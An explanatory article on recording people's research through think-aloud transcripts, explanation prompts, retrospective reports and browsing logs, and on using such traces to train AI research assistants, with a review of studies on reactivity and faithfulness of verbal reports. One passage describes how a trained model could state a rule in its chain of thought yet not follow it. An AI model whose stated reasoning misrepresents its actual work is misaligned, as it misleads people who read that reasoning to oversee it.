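# Think-aloud protocols and browsing logs as training data for AI research assistants

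## What is recorded when people do research, and how it trains an AI assistant

An AI research assistant is a language model (a program that has learned to predict text) that searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer. One way to train it is to show it how people do research. Finished reports are poor material for this because they leave out the searches that found nothing useful, the page the writer gave up on after ten seconds and the point at which the writer began to doubt a source. Developers who want those steps have to record people while they work, or ask them about it. A *trace* is a step-by-step record of a person at work, in words, actions or both. A *demonstration* is a trace used as an example for a model to copy.

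Each way of recording research captures only part of it, and some ways change the research while it is happening. A small fictional case illustrates the differences.

### Ten minutes on gut bacteria

Joan, a fictional character, has ten minutes to find out whether gut bacteria affect mood. Her two sources are real. *The Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments Task Force Recommendations* (Bahji, Brietzke and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 randomised trials in adults with major depression, mostly of probiotics, which are live microbes that people swallow in capsules or food. Twelve trials found a significant improvement and eleven did not. *Clinical effects of probiotic supplementation on depressive symptom severity in adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes an earlier analysis that pooled six trials and found a benefit, which stopped being statistically significant when industry-funded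 studies or trials that involved additional agents were excluded.

Joan is fictional, so we can say what she is thinking. She opens the Canadian review because she once saw the network's name on a leaflet in her doctor's waiting room. She reads the count of trials and takes it to mean the odds are fifty-fifty. In the second review, she reads the sentence about industry money, wonders who paid for all these trials, and runs a search to find out. The table shows these moments in four kinds of record. It makes the generous assumption that her clicks stay the same in all four.

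| | Opens the Canadian review | Reads the count of trials | Searches for the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "Shop, shop, somebody's blog. Canadian Network for Mood, oh, I know them." | "Twelve better, eleven no different. So, coin toss." (A minute of silence.) | "Hang on. Who's paying for these?" |
| Answer to "why did you do that?" | "It's a national task force, so it'll cover all the trials and not just one." | "I wanted the tally before I read any single trial." | "Company money can tilt results. You should always check." |
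| Account given afterwards | "I started from systematic reviews." | "The evidence was about evenly split." | "I was worried about funding, so I looked into it." |
| Browsing log | 14:02:07 query "gut bacteria mood"; 14:02:38 click, result 6 | 14:03:21 scroll to trial results; 14:04:02 back; 14:04:15 click, result 9 | 14:05:06 query "probiotic depression trials who funded" |

*Thinking aloud* means saying one's thoughts as they come during a task, without explaining or justifying them. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told people solving arithmetic puzzles to try to say out loud everything that went through their minds, with almost no other instruction. Of the four records, only Joan's transcript includes the real cause of her first click, but it is messy. She never speaks her search terms, it is unclear what she means by "these", and she says nothing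 during the minute when she leaves one review and finds the other.

An *explanation request* is an instruction to describe, justify or give reasons for one's thoughts or actions during the task. Joan answers it well, but the reasons she gives are better than the ones she had. Somebody asked her for a reason, and "I've seen their leaflet" hardly sounds like one. She may not be hiding anything. Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out in *Verbal Reports as Data* that, for many activities, people may have no direct access to their reasons.

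A *retrospective report* is an account of one's thinking given after the task is done. Joan's reads like the methods paragraph of a decent paper. She leaves out the shops and the blog, and she describes her worry about funding as one she started with, although a chance sentence prompted it three minutes into the work. A model trained on this account would learn a sensible plan but not how a person arrives at one halfway through the task.

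A *browsing log* is an automatic record of queries, pages, clicks, scrolling, typing and times. Joan's log shows her exact search terms and what she did during the minute when she said nothing. It doesn't show why she did it. She could have spent the 41 seconds on the trial results reading carefully or looking out of the window, and a statistician who chose the Canadian review for its methods would leave the same line in the log as Joan with her leaflet. Because nobody needs to say anything, a company can collect logs from people who are busy with something else. Meta announced such a programme for its own staff in April 2026 and suspended it after an internal data leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

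Joan could think aloud while a logger runs. The two records together would cover more than either one alone, but they would still miss any thoughts she didn't say.

### How a recording becomes supervision

To turn Joan's ten minutes into training material, a developer cuts the trace at each action. Each cut pairs a text description of the situation with what she did next, such as "click result 6". The description includes the question, the page on her screen, and perhaps a list of what she has done so far. The developer gives the model this description, and the model assigns a probability to each thing that could follow. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the action Joan took becomes a little more probable. It repeats this for all her actions and those of many other people.

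In symbols, if *s₁, s₂, …* are the situations and *a₁, a₂, …* the recorded actions, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −[ log p(*a₁* | *s₁*) + log p(*a₂* | *s₂*) + … ]

Here p(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the model at first gives Joan's click a probability of 2 per cent. With natural logarithms, that click adds about 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50 per cent, the click adds about 0.7. When the action is a typed query, the model predicts it piece by piece, and each piece adds to the loss in the same way.

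*Imitation training*, also called behaviour cloning or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action or word. "Supervised" means only that the recorded action is treated as the correct answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an early web-browsing model this way on about 6,000 demonstrations, and noted that copying alone does not directly optimise the quality of the answers. The main alternative is *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good results from the model's own attempts and needs no demonstrations. A developer can use both, one after the other.

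The loss does not depend on whether Joan's click was wise or why she made it. Her leaflet was never on her screen, so it is not in the recorded situation. The model has to predict the click from what was there, such as the words "task force", the year, or the position on the results page. Some of these cues would be worth learning and others would be silly. With traces from enough people, private reasons like Joan's may average out and leave the habits that researchers share, although shared habits can also be bad.

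The training pairs can also include words. If the developer places Joan's "oh, I know them" between the situation and the click, the model learns to produce a similar remark before the action. The reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action is its *chain of thought*, and a think-aloud transcript looks like a natural source for one. A bare log has no such text, but developers can supply an *added rationale*, a thought that a person or a model writes into the trace afterward to explain a recorded action. For Joan's click, that would probably be some version of "a task force review will cover all the trials". The loss is computed on an added rationale in the same way as on words that Joan really spoke.

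### Three things "faithful" can mean

Calling a trace like this faithful can mean three different things, and a trace can be faithful in one sense but not in another.

Recording people's work, or asking them about it, can change how they do it. This effect is called *reactivity*. Researchers look for it with a *silent control*, a comparison group that does the same task without speaking or explaining. Wurgaft and colleagues asked 640 people to think aloud while solving puzzles and gave 60 others no instruction to speak. On the puzzles that both groups attempted, the people thinking aloud took 125.1 seconds on average and the others took 117.7, and both groups struggled with much the same puzzles. On this task, talking slowed people down without visibly changing how they worked. The result may not apply to reading medical reviews, which is quite different from solving arithmetic puzzles with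 a three-minute limit. The table above assumes no reactivity, since it gives Joan the same clicks in every row.

*Veridicality* is how closely a report matches the thinking that took place, without omissions or inventions. In the made-up example, "I know them" matches well, as far as it goes. "It's a national task force" matches poorly, though in a real trace nobody could tell that from reading it. A raw browsing log contains no report of thinking, so veridicality hardly applies to it until somebody adds a rationale.

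To find out whether copying such traces makes a good assistant, a developer has to train a model on them and examine the research it does.

A trace can make good training material even if being recorded changed how the person worked (reactivity) and the person misreported their thinking. Suppose the question "why did you open that one?" embarrasses Joan a little, so she makes up the reason about task forces and then, to live up to it, opens two more reviews that she would otherwise have skipped. A model that learns from this to look for reviews covering all the trials, and to compare several of them, has still learned something worth knowing, unlike a model that learns to trust names it has seen before.

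Joan's coin-toss remark is the opposite case. She said what she was thinking as she thought it, and we can suppose that being recorded didn't influence her, but she was wrong. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if luck alone would produce one like it less than one time in twenty. If none of these treatments had any effect, we would expect luck to produce about one significant trial out of 23, but there were twelve. That is some evidence of an effect, unless unpublished failures or biased trials explain it, which is why the question about funding was a good one. Training a model on an accurate record of Joan's reasoning would teach it to misread a table of trials.

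Developers still need to consider reactivity and veridicality even if they test the trained model, because a test can only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. If Joan says "you should always check" funding but her logs show that she checks it one time in ten, a model trained on both her words and her clicks could learn to state the rule and then not follow it. Its answers might still score well, and anyone who read its chain of thought to see how it had worked would be misled.

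### Newell and Simon's transcripts

Researchers have used human traces to build reasoning programs since the beginning of AI. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a working program, the Logic Theorist, that could prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They then compared its behaviour with transcripts of people thinking aloud over logic problems. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), the comparison showed that the program's structure was inadequate. The people were more goal-directed than the program. They chose a step by how well it would move them from their current position towards their goal, a strategy Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis.

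Work on a successor, the General Problem Solver, began in 1957 and centred on that strategy. The program lists the differences between the current state and the goal, takes the most important one, and selects the operation that best reduces it. If something prevents that operation, the program treats the obstacle as a new problem and works on it in the same way. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a trip from Pittsburgh to California. The largest difference is the distance of 2,000 miles, so the traveller needs to fly. The traveller has no ticket and is not at the airport, so buying a ticket and getting to the airport come first.

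The transcripts also showed that people working on logic problems would set the details aside for a moment, sketch a short plan and then fill it in, which the original program could not do. Newell and Simon built a version that solved the whole problem in outline before turning to the details, but it never moved between the two as easily as people did. Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving*, later described this routine as a research strategy: write a program that can solve the problem, collect data "as detailed as possible" on people solving the same problem, look for the differences, and modify the program to match people more closely.

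Analyzing think-aloud transcripts by hand was slow, and Newell and Simon did much of it themselves. Newell and Don Waterman tried to automate the analysis around 1971 but never produced a useful program. Language models can now do it quickly and cheaply. Wurgaft and colleagues found that a person needed about eight hours to code 50 of their transcripts, while a model coded all 4,947 in under two hours for 74 dollars. The model agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

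The General Problem Solver's makers did not train it on transcripts. They read the transcripts, decided what mattered and wrote that into the program by hand, so they could leave out a muddled remark. In imitation training, nobody does this filtering unless the developer arranges it, and Joan's coin toss becomes training data along with everything else. Newell and Simon also wanted to explain human problem solving, and they thought a program did so only to the extent that it used the same processes as people. A transcript that misreported those processes therefore threatened the purpose of their work. The developer of a research assistant can tolerate a good deal of misreporting, provided that training on the transcripts makes the assistant better at research.

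## Asking people to think aloud

Many psychologists distrusted think-aloud transcripts when Newell and Simon relied on them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known attack in 1977. They had people choose between objects and then asked for their reasons. Whether an object was on the left or the right influenced the choice, but people did not mention position (Charness, 2021, *Contributions of K. Anders Ericsson to Experimental Cognitive Psychology*).

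Simon and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson answered the critics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and then in a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). They proposed asking only what a person is attending to at the moment, since people may have no direct access to their reasons, and used a theory of memory to work out when the answers should be reliable.

### From memory to speech

Ericsson and Simon assumed that short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and that long-term memory holds everything else the person knows. A person has to bring something from long-term memory into short-term memory before talking about it, so someone who thinks aloud is voicing part of what is in short-term memory.

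Someone working out 17 × 45 in their head attends at different moments to 7 × 45, the 3 they carry, the subtotal 315 and the answer, 765, and they could say any of these aloud. But the answer to 3 + 4 comes straight from long-term memory with no steps in between, so all they could say is "seven".

A lot of skilled work is like adding 3 + 4, in that people can't report how they do it. Recognising something familiar takes a tenth of a second or less and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. With long practice, the steps of a task that once needed deliberate thought run about ten times faster, and the person can no longer report them. When Joan looked down her search results and said "Shop, shop, somebody's blog", she was reporting what she had recognised, but she couldn't have reported how she recognised it.

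Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, argue that experts who think aloud do voice planning, evaluation and reasoning, which account for much of their skill, even if practice makes some of their thinking unreportable. Charness gives the example of two people asked for the square of 35. One begins "30 × 30 = 900" and the other begins "35 + 5 = 40", which is the first step of a trick that skilled mental calculators use (40 × 30, plus 5 × 5, makes 1,225). Both may give the right answer, so only their speech shows that they used different methods.

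Ericsson and Simon sorted spoken reports into three levels by how much extra work a person does to produce them. At level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just voices it. At level 2, the thought is something like a picture or a position on a screen, and the person has to find words for it. At level 3, the person has to do more thinking before there is anything to say. Asking people for reasons leads to level 3 reports if they weren't already thinking about reasons. So does asking them to report only one kind of thought. For example, drivers who are asked to call out every traffic hazard have to keep checking whether what they just noticed counts as one.

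If this account is right, saying aloud thoughts that are already in words should not change the work, even its speed. Finding words for a picture takes time and some attention, so the work should slow down, and the person should leave some thoughts unspoken when it gets difficult. In both cases the person still attends to the same things in the same order, so accuracy should stay the same. At level 3, accuracy may change, because the reason or description the person has just produced is also in short-term memory, where it can displace something else or suggest a different next step. Work that has become automatic should produce a sketchy transcript but not slow down.

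Ordinary think-aloud instructions permit both level 1 and level 2, so a person who follows them may slow down but should do the task in the usual way. Charness cautions that this may not hold when thoughts are hard to put into words. For example, a beginner describing an electronic circuit diagram might have so much trouble naming the parts that the search for a solution changes as well.

### Wording the instruction

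In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used an instruction that Ericsson advised them on. It tells people to say everything they are thinking from the moment they see a question until they answer it, without planning or explaining what they say, and to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself". The table adapts this instruction to a research task and compares it with an invented one of the sort a developer might write without knowing this literature.

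| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Say whatever goes through your mind, from reading the question to finishing your answer. Don't plan it and don't explain it to me. Talk as you would if nobody were here." | "Talk us through your research. Tell us why you open each page and how you decide whether to trust it." |
| Reminder after a long silence | "Keep talking." | "What are you doing now, and why?" |

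The faulty version asks for reasons, which is a level 3 request. It also reveals what the developer cares about. Ericsson and Simon warned that asking for a particular kind of information can hint at which parts of the task matter, so Joan might start judging the trustworthiness of pages she would otherwise have accepted without question. "What are you doing now" is also a poor reminder, because people often pay no attention to their own movements and have to start watching themselves to answer. If a logger is running, it has already recorded the click.

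A good instruction may not be enough, because people are used to explaining themselves to whoever is listening. Ericsson and Simon found this habit especially strong in students. They recommend a few warm-up problems, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head while talking. Their example of good practice is "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". A listener who doesn't know the problem could hardly follow this, which is a good sign. A volunteer who says "first I'll multiply the units, because that's easiest" is explaining the method and needs another practice problem.

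### The average over 94 studies

In 1980, only a handful of experiments supported the claim that thinking aloud does not affect performance. In one, which Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size, colour and border, and 20 worked on the same problems in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people thinking aloud took about 50 per cent longer.

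Three decades later, *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that each had a silent control, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. For plain thinking aloud, the average correlation with performance was r = –.03, which could not be distinguished from zero. If the two groups are of equal size, that is about six hundredths of a standard deviation, or less than one point on an IQ test.

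People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups, as one would expect from the theory's distinction between levels. Tasks tended to take longer under all the speaking procedures.

Ericsson was testing his own theory, so a reader may want to discount the result a little. But the meta-analysis began with a finding from Charness's laboratory, described below, that was awkward for him. The more serious problem is that an average over many tasks may not hold for the particular task a developer wants to record.

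### Two tasks that moved in opposite directions

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem:

- unscrambling five letters into a word (GORRI makes RIGOR)
- choosing the better of two gambles, such as a .32 chance of $6.90 or a .54 chance of $4.30
- completing the pattern in Raven's matrices, a test made of abstract figures
- adding three three-digit numbers in one's head

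Each student solved one kind of problem silently, one while thinking aloud, and the other two silently with a report after each problem. Each kind had 45 scored problems, and students earned five cents for every correct answer.

Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should not have disrupted the anagrams and gambles, since people think about them in words and numbers. Raven's matrices were riskier because people would have to put pictures into words. Addition was also risky because people must keep rehearsing partial results to avoid losing them, and Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could disrupt such tasks.

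| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Average seconds per correct answer, silent → aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | up .20 | 33.8 → 41.2 |
| Mental addition | down .14 | 14.8 → 15.9 |
| Anagrams | no reliable change | 14.2 → 20.4 |
| Raven's matrices | no reliable change | 35.8 → 38.4 |

Over 45 problems, thinking aloud led to about nine more correct choices between gambles and six fewer correct sums. The drop in correct sums fits the warning about memory, but the improvement on the gambles contradicts the theory. The matrices had looked doubtful beforehand but turned out fine. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers could not yet use theory to predict which tasks were safe, and that the only way to be sure was to run a silent control.

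They speculate that students did better on the gambles because somebody was listening. Working out which gamble pays more on average means multiplying two-digit numbers, and a student who expects a researcher to hear any short cut may do the multiplication properly. If so, the same could happen in a recorded research session, where a person who normally reads only the abstract might open the whole paper.

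In the retrospective conditions, students worked silently and reported afterwards, yet their accuracy mostly moved in the same direction as when students thought aloud. Speaking can't have caused those changes, but perhaps knowing that a report was coming did. The changes could also be due to chance. Only six students did each task silently without reporting, and Russo and colleagues compared every other condition with the six for that task. If the six who did the gambles happened to be bad at multiplication, every other condition would look like an improvement.

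The reports students gave afterwards were themselves poor. When students had only their answer to remind them, they made 4.6 statements per matrix problem, compared with 17.7 from students thinking aloud. On the sums, they left out 82 per cent of the early steps but only 30 per cent of the late ones. When students could see the original sum again, they made 13.3 statements, more than the 10.1 that students made while adding, probably because some were redoing the sum and reporting that. Russo and colleagues had no perfect record of the students' thinking to compare these reports with, but they took the pattern as strong evidence of both forgetting and fabrication.

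### What a near-zero average can hide

Russo and colleagues' results show how an average can mislead. They found no significant difference in accuracy between thinking aloud and silence over all four tasks together, because the gain on gambles and the loss on addition largely cancelled out. The same could happen across 94 studies. If talking helped on half the tasks and hurt as much on the other half, the average effect would be zero, and a developer who took that to mean talking has no effect would be wrong about every task.

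The two situations can be told apart by how widely the studies' results scatter. If the true effect is zero everywhere, the results should differ only as much as chance in choosing participants would produce. A wider scatter means that thinking aloud affects some tasks more than others. Fox and colleagues accounted for whether a task was mainly visual, and the effect stayed near zero. But the two tasks that showed opposite effects in 1989 were both arithmetic, so dividing tasks into visual and non-visual would not separate them.

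When studies reported that thinking aloud had altered people's thinking, Ericsson generally replied that the instructions had usually been wrong. He and Simon wrote in 1998 that nobody had found a change in the sequence of people's thoughts when the instructions were proper, and they pointed to about 30 further studies in the 1993 edition of their book. When a critic produced transcripts in which speaking had clearly changed the thinking, they answered that the transcripts did not count as thinking aloud because the speakers were describing and explaining themselves to somebody.

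That distinction is fair, but it could be used to explain away any unwelcome result. It doesn't easily explain the result of Russo and colleagues, who told students to report their thoughts and did not ask for explanations. One could object that their reminder, "Please tell me what you are thinking", prompts students to address a listener in a way that "keep talking" doesn't. But they used it only about once in every 50 problems, too rarely to account for a gain of twenty percentage points. The small number of students is a better reason to doubt the result.

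Fox and Charness reported a better-supported exception in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (2010). They had 30 younger and 31 older adults do several tasks, with and without thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by 0.73 of a standard deviation, the equivalent of the title's eleven IQ points. In a second experiment with 30 older adults, whose average age was 73, the gain was 0.92 of a standard deviation. The younger adults gained nothing on the matrices, and neither experiment showed an effect on the other tasks, which included mental multiplication.

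Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information. Double and Birney report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019) that Fox and Charness tested this idea and found no support for it, and that the cause is still unknown. The surprise led Fox to work with Ericsson on the meta-analysis. In 2021 Charness still regarded the extent of reactivity as an open question, particularly where people differ. A developer who recruits retired scientists as demonstrators shouldn't assume that results from undergraduates apply to them.

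### Newer tests, and what they measure

Byrd and colleagues gave 99 people on a university campus ten trick questions, such as which place you are in after overtaking the runner in second. The answer is second, though "first" comes to mind more easily. Forty-seven of the participants thought aloud. The silent group sat at the same table, also in front of a researcher, so that being watched could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right answers or on the number of people who fell for the trick.

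With groups of this size, however, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation. In *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, Godfroid and Spino (2015) object to treating such results as proof of no effect. They recommend equivalence tests, in which a researcher decides how small a difference must be not to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. They used both conventional and equivalence tests on advanced learners of English reading short texts, 28 of them thinking aloud and 46 in silence. Thinking aloud did not affect comprehension, but it slightly improved the readers' recognition of invented words planted in the texts.

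Reading is a large part of research, so studies of reading are relevant here, but some of them use "think-aloud" for a different procedure. In *Thinking aloud: effects on text comprehension by children* (2014), McClintock, Pesco and Martin-Chang had children put their understanding of a story into words as they went along, and the children then understood it better. Ericsson and Simon would probably place that procedure at level 3. The study gives no reason to expect the same gain in an adult who only voices their thoughts while reading a medical review.

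Most of these experiments measure whether people got the answer right. Training data needs more than that, because the model copies the steps as well as the answer. Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues, in *Does the thinking aloud condition affect the search for pulmonary nodules?* (2012), had seven specialists in medical radiation examine 30 chest X-rays for small growths, once in silence and once thinking aloud, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but when thinking aloud they took longer to first look at a growth and spent less time looking at it. With seven people this is a pilot study, but anyone who trained a model on those eye movements would be training it on a changed search, and could not detect the change from the accuracy scores.

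Older experiments on problem solving give more encouraging evidence about whether thinking aloud changes the steps people take. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud over logic proofs with 64 who had worked silently at Yale. Both groups tried much the same moves, including dead ends, about equally often. In Ericsson's experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who spoke reached the same subgoals as people who didn't, but the speakers used more moves on the first few puzzles, perhaps because they planned less. However, the silent group entered its moves on a teletype, while the speakers told theirs to an experimenter, so the extra moves may have had nothing to do with thinking aloud.

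Recordings can add considerable information to the answers. Byrd and colleagues found that about a fifth of the correct answers to their trick questions came with no sign of second thoughts, while more than a quarter of the wrong ones came after some reflection. Someone who says "1st obviously. No actually … 2nd" gets the same mark as someone who just says "2nd", but the longer answer shows a person catching a mistake, which a developer might well want a model to learn to do. In about 27 per cent of the recordings, the speaker mentioned having seen some of the questions before, for instance on TikTok. A developer would want to know that too, since those people may have been remembering the answer.

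### Choosing a procedure

Plain thinking aloud is the best-supported way of getting people to talk when the goal is to record how they ordinarily do research. It may still change how they do a given task, and nearly all the evidence comes from short problems with known answers.

The most predictable drawback of thinking aloud is that it slows people down. Wurgaft and colleagues' puzzle solvers were about 6 per cent slower, and MeasuringU, a user-research firm that has run randomised comparisons on travel, property and restaurant websites, puts the average at about 20 per cent. This rarely matters in a laboratory, but it changes the trace of a research task that has a deadline. If Joan takes 20 per cent longer, she does in ten minutes what she would otherwise have done in eight minutes and twenty seconds, and the page she drops may be the one about funding. The collector should lengthen the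 deadline or remove it.

Thinking aloud may change when a person stops searching. In *Thinking aloud influences perceived time* (2015), Hertzum and Holmegaard had people solve code-breaking puzzles and estimate how long each had taken. People working silently overestimated the time by 94 per cent on average, and people thinking aloud by 47 per cent. Someone who feels that less time has passed might search for longer, though the experiment did not test that.

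MeasuringU also found that thinking aloud roughly doubled the number of people who dropped out. The remaining traces come from people who don't mind being recorded while they think aloud, and who may do research differently from others.

Talking will sometimes compete with working for a person's attention, and the collector can decide in advance which takes priority. Russo and colleagues rank a changed task as the worst outcome, followed by gaps in the transcript and then lost time, which usually matters least. The experimenter should therefore tell participants that the research comes first and that they may go quiet when it gets difficult. The experimenter should also rely on the warm-up and use "keep talking" sparingly. Gaps in a transcript are visible and a browsing log will fill part of them, but a search altered by the recording looks like any other. Participants should also be free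 to take notes. The students whose addition suffered had to hold every subtotal in their heads, and a person comparing six trials from memory would be in much the same position.

Some participants should answer the same questions silently, with the same logger running and the same person in the room. The collector can then compare their searches, the pages they opened, when they stopped and their answers with those of the participants who thought aloud.

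A developer might still prefer to ask for explanations, since people in the 94 studies who explained themselves performed better than those who worked in silence.

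## Asking people to explain their reasoning

A developer who wants an assistant to do good research, not just typical research, may reasonably prefer to train it on sessions in which people were asked to explain their reasoning. Those sessions may be better examples if explaining improves people's work. Explaining helps people understand what they read, but it can worsen choices they make by intuition and make it harder to solve problems that require sudden insight.

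### What the question adds

If the developer asks Joan for a reason before every click, she has to find one or make one up, and it can then influence what she does next. This follows from Ericsson and Simon's level 3. The request may also change what she is looking for, from the best page to the one she can best defend. Suppose she is choosing between two pages, scored here with made-up points. Page A gets 6 for merits she could name, such as a recent date, and 1 for merits she only senses, such as a tone like that of other pages that turned out to be reliable. Page B gets 4 and 5. Without the request, she opens B, which has 9 points to A's 7. If she has to defend her choice, she may count only the merits she can name and open A.

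If explaining her reasoning leads someone to ignore her sense of tone, she does worse if that sense is good and better if it is only a prejudice. People may also think harder when they expect to answer for a decision. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which participants made predictions about personality. Those who believed they were publicly accountable thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately.

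### Explaining as a way to learn

The clearest gains come from research on teaching. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 American eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage on the heart and circulation. Fourteen of them explained what each sentence meant after reading it, and at 22 places the experimenter also asked what some part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice. All the pupils were tested before and after, and those who explained improved by 32 percentage points, compared with 22 for the others. The gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points on the harder questions, which covered things the passage didn't state outright, such as why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve.

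One pupil read that the septum divides the heart into two sides, one pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. When explaining this, the pupil compared the septum to a wall and added that it kept the blood from getting mixed up, two ideas that were not in those sentences. A teacher would consider this a success, but for someone who wants to record how the pupil ordinarily reads, it is reactivity, because the transcript now contains thoughts the pupil might never have had alone.

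The experiment was small, and its comparison was uneven. The pupils who explained spent about twice as long on the passage (2 hours 5 minutes against 1 hour 6 minutes), although Chi and colleagues had hoped a second reading would even out the times. But pupils in the comparison group were free to explain sentences to themselves, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues pooled 64 reports on prompting learners to explain material to themselves, covering nearly 6,000 learners. According to *Self-explanation is a powerful learning technique* (Jarrett, 2018), the comparison groups heard explanations from a teacher, took notes, solved more problems or, in some studies, thought aloud without explaining. The average benefit was g = 0.55, a little over half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical learner who explains would outscore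 about 71 per cent of those who don't. Extra study time did not seem to account for the benefit, though the researchers wanted future studies to control for it better.

The meta-analysis measures what people learned, not whether their explanations matched their thinking, which these prompts are supposed to change. A developer can cite it as a reason to expect better-informed demonstrators, but not as evidence that their explanations are faithful.

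The wording of the prompt may matter. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks Bisra's average down by type of prompt. Prompts to explain something had an average effect of 0.68 over 12 studies, and prompts to justify something 0.42 over 20. Asking learners about their own understanding had an effect of only 0.19 over three studies, which could be due to chance. The studies also differed in other ways, and Jarrett reports little evidence that the kind of explanation mattered, except that questions about learners' own understanding had a weak effect. Still, these results give no reason to prefer "justify that" to "explain that". Bisra's *Inducing self-explanation* (2020), a later experiment with 126 people, found that general prompts led to better short answers about a text than either prompts about specific content or no prompts.

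Even in teaching, asking people to explain has drawbacks. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) points to a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes one, a 2013 study by Williams and colleagues in which people learned to sort items into categories. People who had to explain why each item belonged in its category tended to look for a simple rule. When the rule had exceptions, they learned more slowly and made more errors. Similarly, someone reading 23 trials who explains the results by dose, for example, might give less attention to the trials that dose doesn't explain.

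### Choosing by feel

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam. Some wrote down the reasons for their preferences before rating the jams. Schooler and colleagues recount that the ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed quite well with those of expert tasters at *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, while the ratings of students who gave reasons showed little agreement. A second study, of how 243 students chose college courses, also found that introspection moved choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler concluded that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose.

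The reasons that students wrote about the jams correlated strongly with the ratings they then gave. But both had moved away from what the students would have chosen without explaining themselves, so comparing words with actions in explained traces would not reveal the shift.

Expert opinion is a debatable standard for judging jam. In an online discussion of *Thinking Too Much*, a commenter objected that if the experts judge without introspection, students who do the same will naturally agree with them, whether or not the experts are right. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept part of this point. They write that a change of attitude is not necessarily harmful and that the new attitude might be better informed. They still suspect harm because they think people often choose well enough without being asked for reasons. Anyone collecting think-aloud data should therefore ask whether the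 demonstrators' unexplained choices are good. An experienced medical librarian's probably are, but Joan's choice of a name from a leaflet is not especially good.

Recognition can suffer in a similar way. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found in 1990 that people who described a face they had seen were substantially worse at recognising it later, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the Surface*, explain that a description draws attention to single features, such as a nose, at the expense of relations between features, which are hard to put into words. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), citing a 2001 analysis by Meissner and Brigham, notes that the effect is stronger when people have to distinguish similar-looking things and when they perceive them as a whole.

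### Problems that people solve in a flash

A boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital the doctor looks at the boy and gasps, "This child is my son!" People stuck on this riddle need to remember that doctors can be mothers, not reason more carefully from what they already have. Psychologists call such puzzles insight problems, because people tend to get stuck and then see the answer all at once.

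Schooler and colleagues suspected that talking would interfere with solving insight problems. They theorized that it keeps attention on what is already in short-term memory, while the missing idea has to come from long-term memory through a process that nobody can report. In their first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems. After two minutes, the experimenter interrupted them for a minute and a half, during which some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem and others did a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6 per cent of the problems, and the crossword group solved 45.8 per cent.

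A second experiment, with 123 students, tested whether the crossword had helped by giving people a rest. It added a group that worked without interruption. That group solved 51.2 per cent of the problems, the crossword group 47.5 and the writing group 37.3, so rest did not explain the crossword group's advantage over the writing group.

The next two experiments are harder for Ericsson and Simon to explain, because they used plain thinking aloud with proper instructions. Thinking aloud lowered success on insight problems but made almost no difference on problems that people can solve step by step. When Schooler and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gap was 35 percentage points on insight problems and under two on step-by-step problems.

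Some of that gap may come from the choice of puzzles, since both experiments used only the three insight problems on which writing about strategies had previously done the most harm. The experimenter also prompted anyone who had been silent for more than 15 seconds. Durkin had noticed in 1937 that people go quiet just before an insight, so some of the prompts may have interrupted them at that point.

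Later experiments have given mixed results. One did not find the effect in three classic insight puzzles. In another, people who thought aloud had solved fewer problems at the halfway point and for some time afterward, but they caught up by the end. If that pattern holds, talking delays insight more than it prevents it, and the number of solutions lost depends on how soon the recording stops.

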